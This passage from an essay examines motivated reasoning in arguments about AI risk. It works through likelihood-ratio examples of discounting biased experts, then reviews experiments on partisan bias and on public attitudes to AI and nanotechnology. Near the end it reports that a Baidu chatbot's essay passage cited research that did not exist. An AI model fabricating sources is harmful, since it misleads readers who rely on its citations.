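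The same words can be an argument to one listener and testimony to another. A specialist can look for gaps in the argument that a superintelligent system would resist being switched off. Someone who can't follow the argument, or doesn't have time to, is relying on the judgement of the people who find it convincing, and may reasonably ask what those people stand to gain.

Motive can still matter when anyone can check an argument, because an interested party chooses which arguments to present. Ballantyne mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will search for experts who favour her client. Those experts may all be honest, and everything they say may be correct, but the juror should still wonder what the experts the lawyer didn't call would have said.

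### How far to discount a biased expert

The likelihood ratio shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is safe to release, and asks an impartial expert. If the model is safe, the expert has a 90% chance of calling it safe. If it is unsafe, she has a 10% chance of calling it safe by mistake. She is therefore nine times as likely to call the model safe if it is safe as if it is unsafe, which is a likelihood ratio of 9.

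The listener updates by multiplying the odds by the ratio. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

Now suppose the expert owns shares in the company. Say that in 60% of cases she calls the model safe because of her shares, whether or not it is, and in the other 40% she judges as well as before. Out of 100 safe models, she would call 96 safe, 60 because of the shares and 36 on the merits. Out of 100 unsafe models, she would call 64 safe, 60 because of the shares and 4 by honest mistake. The ratio falls to 96/64, or 1.5, and the probability that the model is safe rises only from 50% to 60%.

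Her report is now much weaker evidence, but it still slightly favours the claim. If her shares led her to call every model safe, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 50%, as with the stuck thermometer. For her report to count against the claim, she would have to be more likely to call a model safe when it was unsafe than when it was safe. This could happen if the company hired outside experts to praise its models only when its own tests had gone badly. An ordinary conflict of interest doesn't have that effect, so "she is paid to say it" is a reason to move back toward one's prior belief, not to believe the opposite.

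Statements against a speaker's interest deserve attention because that interest can't explain them. On these assumptions, the expert calls a model unsafe only when her shares have not determined her answer. She would do so for 4 of the 100 safe models and 36 of the 100 unsafe ones, so her warning is nine times as likely when the model is unsafe. It would lower the listener's probability that the model is safe from 50% to 10%, as an impartial expert's warning would.

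To use this reasoning, a critic has to know which claims would serve the interest in question. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that his company had no plan yet, he was speaking against its interest if customers and regulators want reassurance, but in its favour if investors are attracted by the idea of a technology too powerful to control. A critic who chooses between these interpretations only after hearing what Hubinger said can discount any statement.

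The figures here are invented, and nobody can measure how often owning shares determines what an expert says. But critics who put numbers on the effect have to state what they are assuming. A critic who dismisses an expert completely is assuming that the expert would have been just as likely to give the same report if the facts had been the opposite.

### Discounting only one side

Suppose a second expert calls the same model unsafe. He has built his career on warning about AI, and his motive distorts his judgement exactly as much as her shares distort hers. The listener can treat the two reports in four ways.

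| How the listener treats the reports | Odds that the model is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takes both at full strength | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Discounts both | 1.5 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Discounts only the report that it is unsafe | 9 to 1.5 | 86% |
| Discounts only the report that it is safe | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |

The reports cancel out if the listener treats them alike. A listener who notices only the second expert's career becomes 86% sure that the model is safe, while one who notices only the first expert's shares becomes 86% sure that it isn't. Both can correctly explain why the opposing expert is biased, but they have heard the same two reports, which together favour neither side.

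If the listener then hears a second pair of equally biased experts, independent of the first, and discounts them in the same one-sided way, the odds rise from 6:1 to 36:1, a probability of about 97%. A person can therefore become nearly certain by reading widely if they check the interests only of people they disagree with. This habit is easy to fall into because people see bias in others more readily than in themselves.

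People don't always have to discount both sides equally. If only the second expert had a motive, 86% would be correct. In *Bias defended*, a reply to critics, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the doubt that disagreement creates. Few people would say that a climate scientist has to give an oil company consultant's view as much weight as their own.

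It is hard to know that you are the unbiased one in a disagreement. Another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, says he thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and that this lets him partly discount their disagreement. He admits that this risks sounding "like a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne replies that people tend to judge themselves this favourably and can't reliably detect their own bias by looking inward, so Fumerton would need some other reason to think he is unbiased. Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgement without her noticing. She needs an oxygen detector, because if she rechecked her fuel calculation, the check would seem fine to her whether or not her judgement was impaired.

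Two scientists studying the effect experienced it themselves when they sat in a steel chamber and took notes while a pump lowered the air pressure. Onlookers saw that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, and opened an emergency tap. The scientists' notes from that moment contain a barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

Ballantyne isn't sure what the equivalent of an oxygen detector for bias would be. He points to recusal, in which a journal editor who might be biased hands the decision to someone else. Readers of an argument about AI can't hand their opinions over, but they can do something similar by deciding how much an interest should count before they know who has it. Someone who thinks $1 million in shares should halve the weight they give an expert's opinion can then apply the same reduction to an expert they like.

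### Who bothers to write criticism

Selection can make evidence lopsided even when a reader treats every source fairly. A critic of effective altruism who also doubts that AI will cause human extinction explained how this happens in an essay on what the critic calls "motivation gaps".

The essay begins with a man named Dave who has never thought about God. Two polite Christians come to his door with brochures and well-prepared arguments. Dave wants to hear both sides, so he waits for atheists to knock, but none do. When he looks for atheists online, he finds rude jokes and people complaining about their parents, and he concludes that God probably exists.

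Dave hasn't considered which people choose to campaign about religion. A person who believes that souls are at stake has a strong reason to spend weekends going door to door, while most people who don't believe in God would rather do something else. Those who do campaign against religion are often angry at it, so the atheists Dave finds are much ruder than the average atheist. He would have found much the same kinds of people whether or not God existed.

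The writer, who is an atheist but says the case proves nothing about God, thinks the same gap distorts the debate about AI risk. People who expect a catastrophe have a strong motive to write careful articles, set up organisations and prepare replies to objections. The writer estimated funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars and found almost no organisations devoted to scepticism. People who find the danger implausible mostly ignore it and work on something else. Those who write criticism anyway tend to have another motive, such as anger at the movement, dislike of its leaders, politics or enjoyment of mockery, and this shows in their writing.

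A student who looks up both sides will therefore find polished warnings and bad-tempered replies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she finds mostly poor criticism if the warnings are right, and a 75% chance if they are wrong. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, which would raise her confidence in the warnings from 50% to about 55%. Poor criticism is weak evidence that a cause is right, because she should expect it either way.

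The writer acknowledges that the argument doesn't show that the less motivated side is correct. Campaigners against ozone-damaging chemicals, for example, cared more than their opponents and were right. A gap in motivation can also close when a cause starts to threaten somebody's money or politics. Climate denial is false, but it is well funded and elaborate because fossil-fuel companies had a reason to pay for it. The writer expected technology companies to start funding sceptics of AI risk if regulation began to affect the companies.

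One reader objected that the essay overstates the role of motivation. The reader argued that people who write carefully about AI risk would not write hostile articles if they lost their funding, and that many people who gave early warnings lost money and standing for it. Another reader answered that motivation is not sufficient for careful work but is necessary, because even a scrupulous sceptic won't spend months on a rebuttal if she thinks the subject is unimportant.

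The writer suggests imagining how strong the critics' case would be if they too had a hundred full-time advocates, and giving more attention to good criticism when it appears. Paying people who have no stake to study the question is more practical. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by recruiting superforecasters, whatever their views on AI, and paying them to study the extinction question and discuss it with people who were worried. The superforecasters' final estimates were much lower than the worried group's. Recruiting people this way corrects for who volunteers an opinion, but it doesn't guarantee a right answer, since superforecasters also underestimated AI progress.

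## How experiments detect motivated reasoning, and why it is hard to isolate

The calculation of how far to discount a biased expert used an invented figure for how often her answer depended on her shares. Psychologists run experiments to find out how much wishes and interests distort judgement. Most of these experiments are about politics, where it is easy to find people who want opposite things to be true. In the standard design, researchers ask people for their view on an issue, show them evidence for and against it, and compare how they rate the two kinds of evidence.

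In a famous 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty realistic but fictitious studies of whether it deters murder. Some found that it did, and others, using the same methods, found that it increased murders. On average, people in both groups thought the research was better when its result agreed with them. In 2003 Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans a welfare policy and told them that one party or the other strongly supported it. Both groups liked the same policy better when they thought their own party supported it.

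*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 American experiments of this kind, with 18,815 participants. The average correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it was a modest 0.245, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Seth Herd estimates that this is like rating a piece of evidence 4 out of 7 instead of 3.5. Liberals and conservatives were about equally biased, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255. But when Ditto and colleagues surveyed 951 visitors to a research website, supporters of each party thought the other side was much more biased than their own.

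The results varied widely around the average. Some experiments found almost no bias, while Cohen's found a correlation of about 0.7. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, about half the average for the published ones. This may mean that journals prefer striking results, although another statistical check found no sign of this.

### Attacking some arguments and choosing others

Ratings show that people treat evidence unequally, but not what they do while reading it. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied this in two experiments with 126 and 136 politics students at Stony Brook University. The students rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action while a computer secretly timed them. Taber and Lodge told them to set their feelings aside and said they would have to explain the controversy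 to other students, which should have made them more careful.

Students with strong views still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on unwelcome arguments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly spent about four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25–50%. In the second experiment, the students also wrote down their thoughts about four of the arguments. They recorded far more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than welcome ones, and almost all of their thoughts about the unwelcome arguments were attacks.

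In another task, students chose eight arguments to read from a board of sixteen, each labeled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association. The most knowledgeable students chose 70–75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. Those who opposed stricter gun control typically read six arguments from their own side and two from the other.

A review by Hart and colleagues (2009) found the same preference across many studies. According to Herd's summary, the average odds ratio was 1.92. If someone with no preference would choose evenly, this means people chose almost twice as many congenial sources as uncongenial ones, or about 66 in every 100 choices.

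Taber and Lodge also found that knowledgeable students, and those with strong views, held more extreme opinions after the tasks than before. They admit that many earlier attempts to show this had failed. The groups they compared were small, with about 40 students in each.

All these results have possible explanations that don't involve wishes. A student who supports gun control may do so because she finds the arguments for it strong, so we should expect her to rate them highly. Ditto and colleagues left the Stony Brook experiments out of their analysis because opposing essays differ in more than their conclusions. Even the death penalty experiment, where only the results differed, has such an explanation. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) point out that it can be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes, because it is less plausible. If a bathroom scale shows that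 someone gained 20 kilograms overnight, they should suspect the scale, and they will spend longer checking it than if it showed yesterday's weight.

### Why a motive can look like a different starting point

Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, proved that this problem has no solution in one natural model of motivated reasoning. His preprint *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* shows that in this model, for every person whose wishes affect their beliefs, there is a possible person with no such wishes who would believe exactly the same things after seeing any evidence. Little, who published the result in its final form in 2025, calls this second person the "Fully Bayesian Equivalent". The two differ only in how probable they thought the claim was to begin with (their prior beliefs).

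Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, gives the formula behind this. A person with a motive updates the odds in the usual way, and then multiplies the result by a weight that depends on how much they like each possible answer. For a claim that is either true or false:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × weight of the motive

Suppose Anna's information justifies a 50% prior that a claim is true, or odds of 1 to 1. She sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, which should bring her to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. But she dislikes the claim and treats the ratio as 2, so she ends at 2 to 1, or 67%. Ben doesn't care whether the claim is true, but his prior is 33%, or odds of 1 to 2. He sees the same evidence, multiplies his odds by the full 4 and also reaches 2 to 1. An observer who sees only that both are 67% sure can't tell which of them has a motive.

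Different evidence wouldn't distinguish Anna from Ben. If the evidence had pointed against the claim with equal strength, a ratio of 1/4, both would have ended at odds of 1 to 8, or 11%. Asking for their opinions beforehand wouldn't distinguish them either, because in Little's model the motive affects beliefs before any evidence arrives. Anna's dislike of the claim would already have lowered her estimate from 50% to 33%, the same answer Ben would have given.

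The proof applies to a motive that acts as one fixed pull on the conclusion. It would not apply if Anna halved the ratio for every new piece of evidence for the claim. After two independent pieces, each with a ratio of 4, she would then be at 4 to 1, or 80%, while Ben would be at 8 to 1, or 89%. The difference could reveal her motive, though an observer would still have to rule out that she distrusted the sources. Enough evidence will overwhelm a fixed pull, but a motive that weakens each new piece of evidence could keep Anna and Ben disagreeing for much longer.

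In Little's model, there is always a prior that would make a person's response to news rational. Showing that people respond differently to the same news therefore doesn't prove that they are biased, and finding such a prior doesn't prove that they have no motive. Ditto and colleagues (2019), replying to critics, said that they had chosen the studies least open to this kind of explanation, which makes it less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

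### Experiments that assign the motive

If researchers assign a motive at random, people with and without it should have the same prior beliefs on average. In the 2024 conference paper *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola says most scholars now agree that only experiments that change people's wishes can settle the question, but argues that nobody had yet done this cleanly. Some experiments come close to doing so.

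One experiment uses the Wason card task, which the World Economic Forum used to illustrate confirmation bias. The cards might show A, K, 3 and 8, with the rule that every card with a vowel has an odd number on the back. To test the rule, people need to turn over the A and also the 8, because a vowel behind the 8 would break the rule. Herd cites a review of 228 experiments in which only about a quarter of people turned over the card equivalent to the 8.

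Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave some participants a reason to want the rule to be false. As Herd describes the study, they falsely told these participants something about themselves that made the rule confirm a negative stereotype about them or imply that they might die early. About 50% of these people looked for disconfirming evidence correctly, compared with about 15% of the others. The motive therefore made people reason better, since the right way to test the rule is to turn over the card that could refute it. An opponent with an obvious motive may likewise be the one who finds the real flaw in an argument. The experiment doesn't fully remove the problem of priors, because someone who feels healthy also has a reason to doubt that they will die early.

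Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used a motive that had nothing to do with what people already knew. They gave participants a personality test, falsely told them that their personality matched a certain national character, and randomly assigned them to a group such as "team France". The participants then judged information that was flattering or unflattering to the group. Herd reports a small bias that was very unlikely to be due to chance. It is impressive that such a trivial loyalty had any effect. A career or a lifelong political identity might well have a larger one, but this experiment can't show how much larger.

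Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already expect (their priors) by measuring both. They asked people to rate the methods of scientific studies, without telling some of them the results. According to Herd, people who knew that a result went against their politics and beliefs rated the methods much lower than people who didn't know the result. Wishes had an effect separate from that of priors. This is useful evidence, but less conclusive than random assignment, because a wish may already have shaped the prior a person reports. Also, if a questionnaire measures priors imprecisely, some of their effect can look like the effect of a wish.

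Thaler's experiment in *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes the prior irrelevant. People first answer a factual question with the number that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that may or may not be reliable then tells them that the true number is higher or lower than their answer. Given that answer, a reliable source and an unreliable one are equally likely to say "higher", so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives people no information about whether to trust the source. Yet people tended to trust the source more when its message moved them toward what they wanted to believe.

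### When arguing matters more than loyalty

These experiments use somewhat artificial information, since real news seldom comes with a known likelihood ratio. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) instead used real American ballot proposals and varied the order in which people learned things. Someone who updates rationally should end with the same belief whatever order the facts come in. But if learning that their party supports a proposal motivates people to ignore objections to it, the party's support should affect their beliefs more when they learn of it before reading the objections.

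In one experiment, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans saw politicians' endorsements and a reason to vote for or against each proposal. They showed the usual signs of bias. They rated reasons that fitted their prior view about 10 points higher out of 100, and their party's endorsement influenced their vote more than twice as much as a good reason did. But it made no difference whether they saw the endorsement or the reason first. They seem to have treated the endorsement as information, which is reasonable for someone who thinks their own party usually supports better policies.

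In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari left the parties out and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the facts, those who had to argue for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who had to argue against it. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing their side beforehand had apparently changed how they took in the facts.

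The researchers suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. If so, the same could be true of people who argue about AI in public every week, whichever side they take. However, order can affect memory for reasons other than motive, and the direct memory tests in the second experiment did not give a clear result. Reading a short list of endorsements may also not have made people care enough about their party for a motive to show.

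Clear evidence can shift the views of even loyal partisans. *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?* (Onishi, 2026) uses a national survey that was under way in Britain when a video about the "Partygate" scandal over government parties came out unexpectedly. After the video, even the governing party's supporters rated the government's performance lower. Onishi argues that people are less likely to reason their way around severe misconduct when the evidence is good and it is obvious who is responsible. *Learning Together Slowly* (Hill, 2017) found that people learned political facts as "cautious Bayesians", who moved toward the evidence but not as far as they should have.

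### What failed to replicate

One of the most dramatic findings about motivated reasoning, the backfire effect, has not held up. It occurs when people who see evidence against a belief come to hold it more strongly. According to Orringer's student thesis, a 2010 study by Nyhan and Reifler sparked interest in the effect. If it were common, showing a doubter better evidence would be useless or counterproductive. But Wood and Porter (2019) could not reproduce it, even in fairly similar situations. Herd concludes that the effect is real but rare, and oddly specific to beliefs about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

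Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect beliefs about science, gave people data that, read correctly, supported or contradicted their politics. A blog post, *Kahan and the Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, quotes his finding that people who are good with numbers were more inclined than others to dismiss unwelcome data as flawed. Kahan concluded that this kind of reasoning reflects too much rationality, not too little. The blogger objects that being rational only when it helps your cause is still too little rationality.

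Later work weakened the finding itself. Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, gave people a similar task and offered some of them a little money to report accurately what they had learned. They found that part of the apparent bias came from people who had evidently understood the unwelcome data but preferred not to report it. Herd says the effect of numeracy has since failed to replicate. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs after they saw new evidence with what Bayes' rule required. It found little evidence that analytical thinkers were more biased, and more analytical people came closer to the correct answer.

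This removes much of the support for the idea that clever people are the best at denial because they can always think of another objection. Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students did produce more objections and show more bias, but they were tested on political facts, such as how many votes Congress needs to override a veto. Someone can know a lot about politics without being especially good at reasoning. Knowing more also gives people more good reasons for what they think. A critic who says that a professor doubts AI because intelligent people are skilled at fooling themselves is therefore relying on a weak generalisation. But the professor can't simply cite her intelligence in reply, because on Herd's reading of the research, intelligence and expertise don't usually reduce bias either.

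### How small biases might compound

Most experiments measure one stage of thinking. Herd argues that this makes bias look smaller than it is, because forming an opinion on a hard question takes many stages and each one affects the next. People frame the question, choose what to read, judge it, and later remember some of it better than the rest. They also rely on other people, who have gone through the same stages with biases of their own.

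Framing is the hardest of these to measure. Herd illustrates it with two 2022 assessments of the danger from AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed conditions that must all be met to avoid a catastrophe, thought each was unlikely, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. A long list of requirements makes any outcome look improbable, so it matters which outcome the list is for. Herd thinks a newcomer's initial conclusion could depend heavily on which framing they met first, though he doesn't claim that either man is stuck with his own.

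Herd estimates how such effects might combine by treating each bias as a piece of false evidence with its own likelihood ratio. For a typical person he uses 1.25 for framing, 1.9 for choosing evidence, 1.12 for judging it and 1.1 for memory, which multiply to about 2.9. Four similar ratios for the influence of other people bring the product to about 9. He reduces this to 6.6 because the biases won't always push in the same direction. Someone whose evidence justified 50% confidence would then feel 86% sure.

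| Kind of thinker | Combined bias, as a likelihood ratio (Herd's estimate) | What a justified 50% becomes (Herd's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Works very hard to correct for bias | 1.39 | 58% |
| Chooses evidence carefully but makes less effort at other stages | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical | 6.60 | 86% |
| Highly motivated and in an echo chamber | 44.70 | 97% |

No experiment has measured these totals, and Herd says he almost left them out. He based the figures for choosing, judging and remembering evidence loosely on experiments, but he calls the figure for framing a "pure wild guess". He also assumes that other people's biases are about as large as one's own. Some of the experimental figures may overstate bias, because they include reasonable differences in prior belief.

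Reading 1.9 times as many congenial articles also does not by itself imply a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If each article is independent evidence with a ratio of 2 for its own side, someone who reads six congenial articles and three uncongenial ones ends up with a ratio of 8, because each of the three extra articles doubles it. If the articles all repeat one argument, the extra reading should hardly matter. The argument that biases compound is plausible without the exact numbers, but those numbers could be much too high or too low.

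In Herd's model, the careful chooser and the typical thinker differ only in which evidence they and the people they trust choose to look at. They frame questions, judge evidence and remember it with the same bias. If his estimates are roughly right, a typical person could go from 86% to 69% by reading both sides almost equally and relying on people who do the same, without judging what they read any more fairly.

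## Evidence on motivated reasoning about technology and AI

Many people formed an opinion of AI before they knew much about it. The same was true of nanotechnology, which involves making things on the scale of atoms and molecules, in December 2006. That month, Dan Kahan's research group tested how Americans respond to learning about nanotechnology. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) reports the results, and *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) describes the experiment in more detail.

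### Learning about nanotechnology

Polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology mostly approved of it, so some researchers expected approval to spread as more people learned about the technology. Kahan's group expected people to divide according to their values instead. They argued that people more readily believe an activity is safe if they admire it and dangerous if they look down on it. They call this tendency cultural cognition.

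About 1,850 people from a national online panel answered a questionnaire that placed them on two scales, one running from individualist to communitarian and the other from hierarchical (comfortable with rank and authority) to egalitarian. About 1,500 of them read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph about benefits, such as cheaper energy and new treatments for disease, and one about risks, such as particles that might be harmful to inhale. Everyone then rated nanotechnology from 1 (the risks greatly outweigh the benefits) to 4 (the benefits greatly outweigh the risks).

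| Group | Average rating, definition only | Average rating, balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The information did not change the overall average, but it shifted hierarchical individualists toward seeing benefits and egalitarian communitarians toward seeing risks. Given only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly more favourable than hierarchical individualists. Given the balanced paragraphs, they were 0.24 points less favourable on a four-point scale. This modest change passed only a fairly lenient statistical test, and the four informed groups averaged fewer than 100 people each.

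To explain the split, Braman and colleagues argue that individualists resist warnings about technology because the warnings could justify restraining markets, and that egalitarians welcome them because they resent industry as a source of inequality. On this account the motive comes from a person's values and doesn't require fear or greed. But the experiment measured people's values and did not measure what they wanted to be true. Someone who remembers companies hiding hazards has a reason to take the line about harmful particles seriously. The groups began with similar opinions of nanotechnology, but they probably had different prior beliefs about industry, which could have produced the same split.

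People can also form opinions about a technology before they know much about it. According to a research brief from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009), about 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, yet 90% had a view from the outset on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. They can't have had much evidence about nanotechnology, so they may have relied on a gut feeling, as the brief suggests, or on their experience of other technologies.

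People who already knew about nanotechnology liked it more. Among participants who had read only a definition of it, 81% of those already familiar with it thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about nuclear power, mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Braman and colleagues concluded that something else, such as an individualistic outlook, made people both relaxed about risk and curious about new technology.

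They also warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, but early survey data showed little sign of this. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, analysed answers to a US national survey from 2006 and 2010 on six scientific issues. Americans were divided by politics, religion or both on climate change, evolution, stem cells and the Big Bang, and generally more so if they had more education or scientific knowledge. On nanotechnology and genetically modified food, views did not clearly differ by politics, and divisions were no wider among more educated people, although religious fundamentalists viewed nanotechnology less favourably. The data end in 2010, so they cannot show whether opinion divided later.

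Balanced information doesn't usually harden individual opinions either. In *Contested science* (2021), Said, Fischer and Anders had 354 Americans read four short texts on the benefits of nanotechnology and four on its risks. Only about 9% ended up with a more extreme version of their initial opinion, and the average opinion moved slightly toward the middle. On climate change the figure was about 12%. Kahan's group compared averages for people with different values, so both results can be right. Together they suggest that the average opinions of people with different values may move further apart without most individuals becoming more extreme.

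These studies are about risks and benefits, so they bear more on claims about AI's risks than on claims about its capabilities. There is some sign that values matter for views about AI too. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports earlier research in which individualists had more positive attitudes to AI. This is a correlation with an attitude, so it doesn't show whether the individualists wanted AI to be good or had different beliefs about it.

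### The same work with a different label

Researchers can test reactions to AI by describing the same work to everyone and changing only who they say does it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, did this with 1,850 Germans, using tasks involved in running organised political discussions. Each participant read descriptions of six tasks, such as checking facts or summarising arguments. The researchers said that AI would do three of them, picked at random, and that people would do the other three.

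People were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, when AI was doing the task. This penalty was smaller among people who thought AI was good for society and larger among those who thought it risky. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the United States and Britain, where people who already saw AI as risky reacted more harshly to a campaign that used it to contact voters.

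Both experiments linked attitudes to prior beliefs about AI, but neither measured a motive. A person who thinks AI is dangerous has an ordinary reason to want humans in charge of political debate. The results also provide little evidence about capability claims. The German measure of quality combined whether a discussion would find the best policy, whether it would be fair and whether people would trust it, so a low rating could reflect doubts about an AI moderator's fairness rather than its competence.

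Other experiments test attitudes to people who use AI. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and to judge its sender. They thought much less of the sender when they knew that AI had written the message. This may not be prejudice, since a sender who has AI write a personal message has put less effort into it. When the researchers did not mention AI, participants judged the sender as favourably as if a person had written every word, although 46% of them had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. People eager to find fault with AI would presumably have been more suspicious.

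*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used a stricter test, in which workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers and earned money for accurately predicting how many questions those people would answer correctly in a second job. Each profile gave the person's accuracy in the first job and how much they had relied on AI. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised the score by about one point, while an extra percentage point of reliance on AI lowered it by 0.36. Someone who relied on AI 10 points more therefore needed about 3.6 points more accuracy to get the same score.

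The workers kept this penalty even though a wrong prediction could cost them money and they knew what it was like to be judged for using AI. A worker might well mark down a colleague who gets good results from AI out of envy, or because the worker thinks that the AI deserves the credit and that the colleague might do worse next time. The experiment measured beliefs about people who use AI, so it doesn't show what the workers thought AI could do.

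### Comparing oneself with AI

People normally feel envy when they compare themselves with someone and come off worse. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found that comparison with AI tends to be more flattering. People who believed AI had made the creative work they saw became more confident in their own creative ability than people who believed a human peer had made it. They were also more willing to try writing a story themselves. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the effect was strongest among people who thought AI was less talented at that kind of work.

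This is evidence against envy of the machine, at least for people who don't think much of its work. But it suggests another motive for doubting AI. If a low opinion of AI makes people feel talented, they have something to lose by giving up that opinion. The experiments don't show how people came to hold it, though. A writer might think AI writes badly because she has read a lot of bad AI writing.

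People can also judge AI work harshly when they have no rival to envy. In the first study in *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), participants rated creative work they had made with AI as less creative and less authentic than work they had made without it, and they felt more guilt and shame about it. The pieces were different, so those made with AI may really have been less creative. The result is mostly about people's attitudes to their own work, and it suggests that some of the discomfort around AI art comes from feeling that the work isn't one's own rather than from envy of someone else's success.

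### Threats to work, skill and human identity

To test for denial, researchers need to vary how threatening AI seems and see whether people's ratings of its abilities change.

The closest thing to such a test is Wang (2026), *Defending Human Identity*, a conference abstract that summarises ten studies. Wang studied the zero-sum belief that whatever AI gains, humans lose. This belief made AI seem a greater threat to human identity, and people defended themselves in two ways, one of which Wang calls "competence denial". The effect was stronger when AI was superior and weaker when the task was dangerous.

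Ignorance doesn't easily explain that pattern. If people doubted AI only because they had not seen it do well, better performance should weaken their resistance, not strengthen it. The pattern is the best evidence that some people play down AI's abilities to protect their sense of being human. The exception for dangerous tasks fits that motive, because few people base their pride on such work. This evidence bears directly on claims about what AI can do, but the abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the effect could be large or very small. The finding also doesn't show how many of AI's critics are in denial, or that any particular critic is.

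Measuring the threat is difficult too. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) describes two experiments in which people read about an AI system or a person helping them at work, sometimes when they hadn't asked for help. They then said whether they agreed with statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Someone might agree because the helper seemed so good. People can therefore feel threatened by AI and still think highly of it, like the mathematicians who mourned because they accepted what AI could do.

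Experiments on threats to jobs have mostly measured how people present themselves. PsyPost reports a series in which people read about either automation or competition from foreign workers, then chose skills to mention in an imaginary cover letter. Those who read about automation were more likely to emphasise creativity. Science and engineering students near graduation also became more interested in creative training. These results fit Louis Rosenberg's observation that people in denial like to think machines will never be creative. But emphasising creativity is also sensible for anyone who expects machines to take over technical work first, and the researchers did not measure how good participants thought AI was.

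*What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey in which workers in seven of nine occupational groups were *less* pessimistic about AI's wider impact if they expected it to affect their own jobs more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fear for one's job turned people against AI. These workers may have been using AI already and found it helpful. In the survey's British sample, however, people who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were more likely to think the political and economic system was "rigged". Both results are about attitudes, and a survey can't show which came first, but they are a reason not to guess someone's opinion of AI from their occupation.

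Many workers underestimate what machines can do in their own line of work, according to research by Lergetporer and colleagues cited in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers. The research also found that workers changed their training plans when they learned how much of their occupation machines could do, even though they had a strong motive to deny it. Denial may have affected some of them, but ignorance explains the result more simply.

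*Beliefs about Bots* also cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues of radiologists, whose skill and income AI could plausibly threaten. The radiologists gave AI's predictions too little weight, possibly to defend their status. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own information, an ordinary statistical mistake that would normally lead people to give a second opinion too much weight. This second mistake suggests that, whatever their motive, they found it hard to combine two sources of evidence.

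Less of the research on motives deals with claims about AI risk. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which people judged an AI system to be more harmful when the researchers described it as autonomous. People who saw more harm were also more cautious about AI in general, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. No motive is needed to explain this, since a system that acts by itself can do damage without anyone telling it to. Describing AI as autonomous did not, however, raise support for regulating it.

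### Does opinion of AI change how people read its work?

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked why people who see the same AI output disagree about AI's reasoning ability. They gave Chinese university students two passages, one from each of two versions of a student's essay on why Chinese children lack critical thinking. Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan wrote the first passage, and the student wrote the second. The AI passage was clearly organised but dull, and it cited research that did not exist. The human passage was vivid and full of familiar examples, but opinionated and weakly argued.

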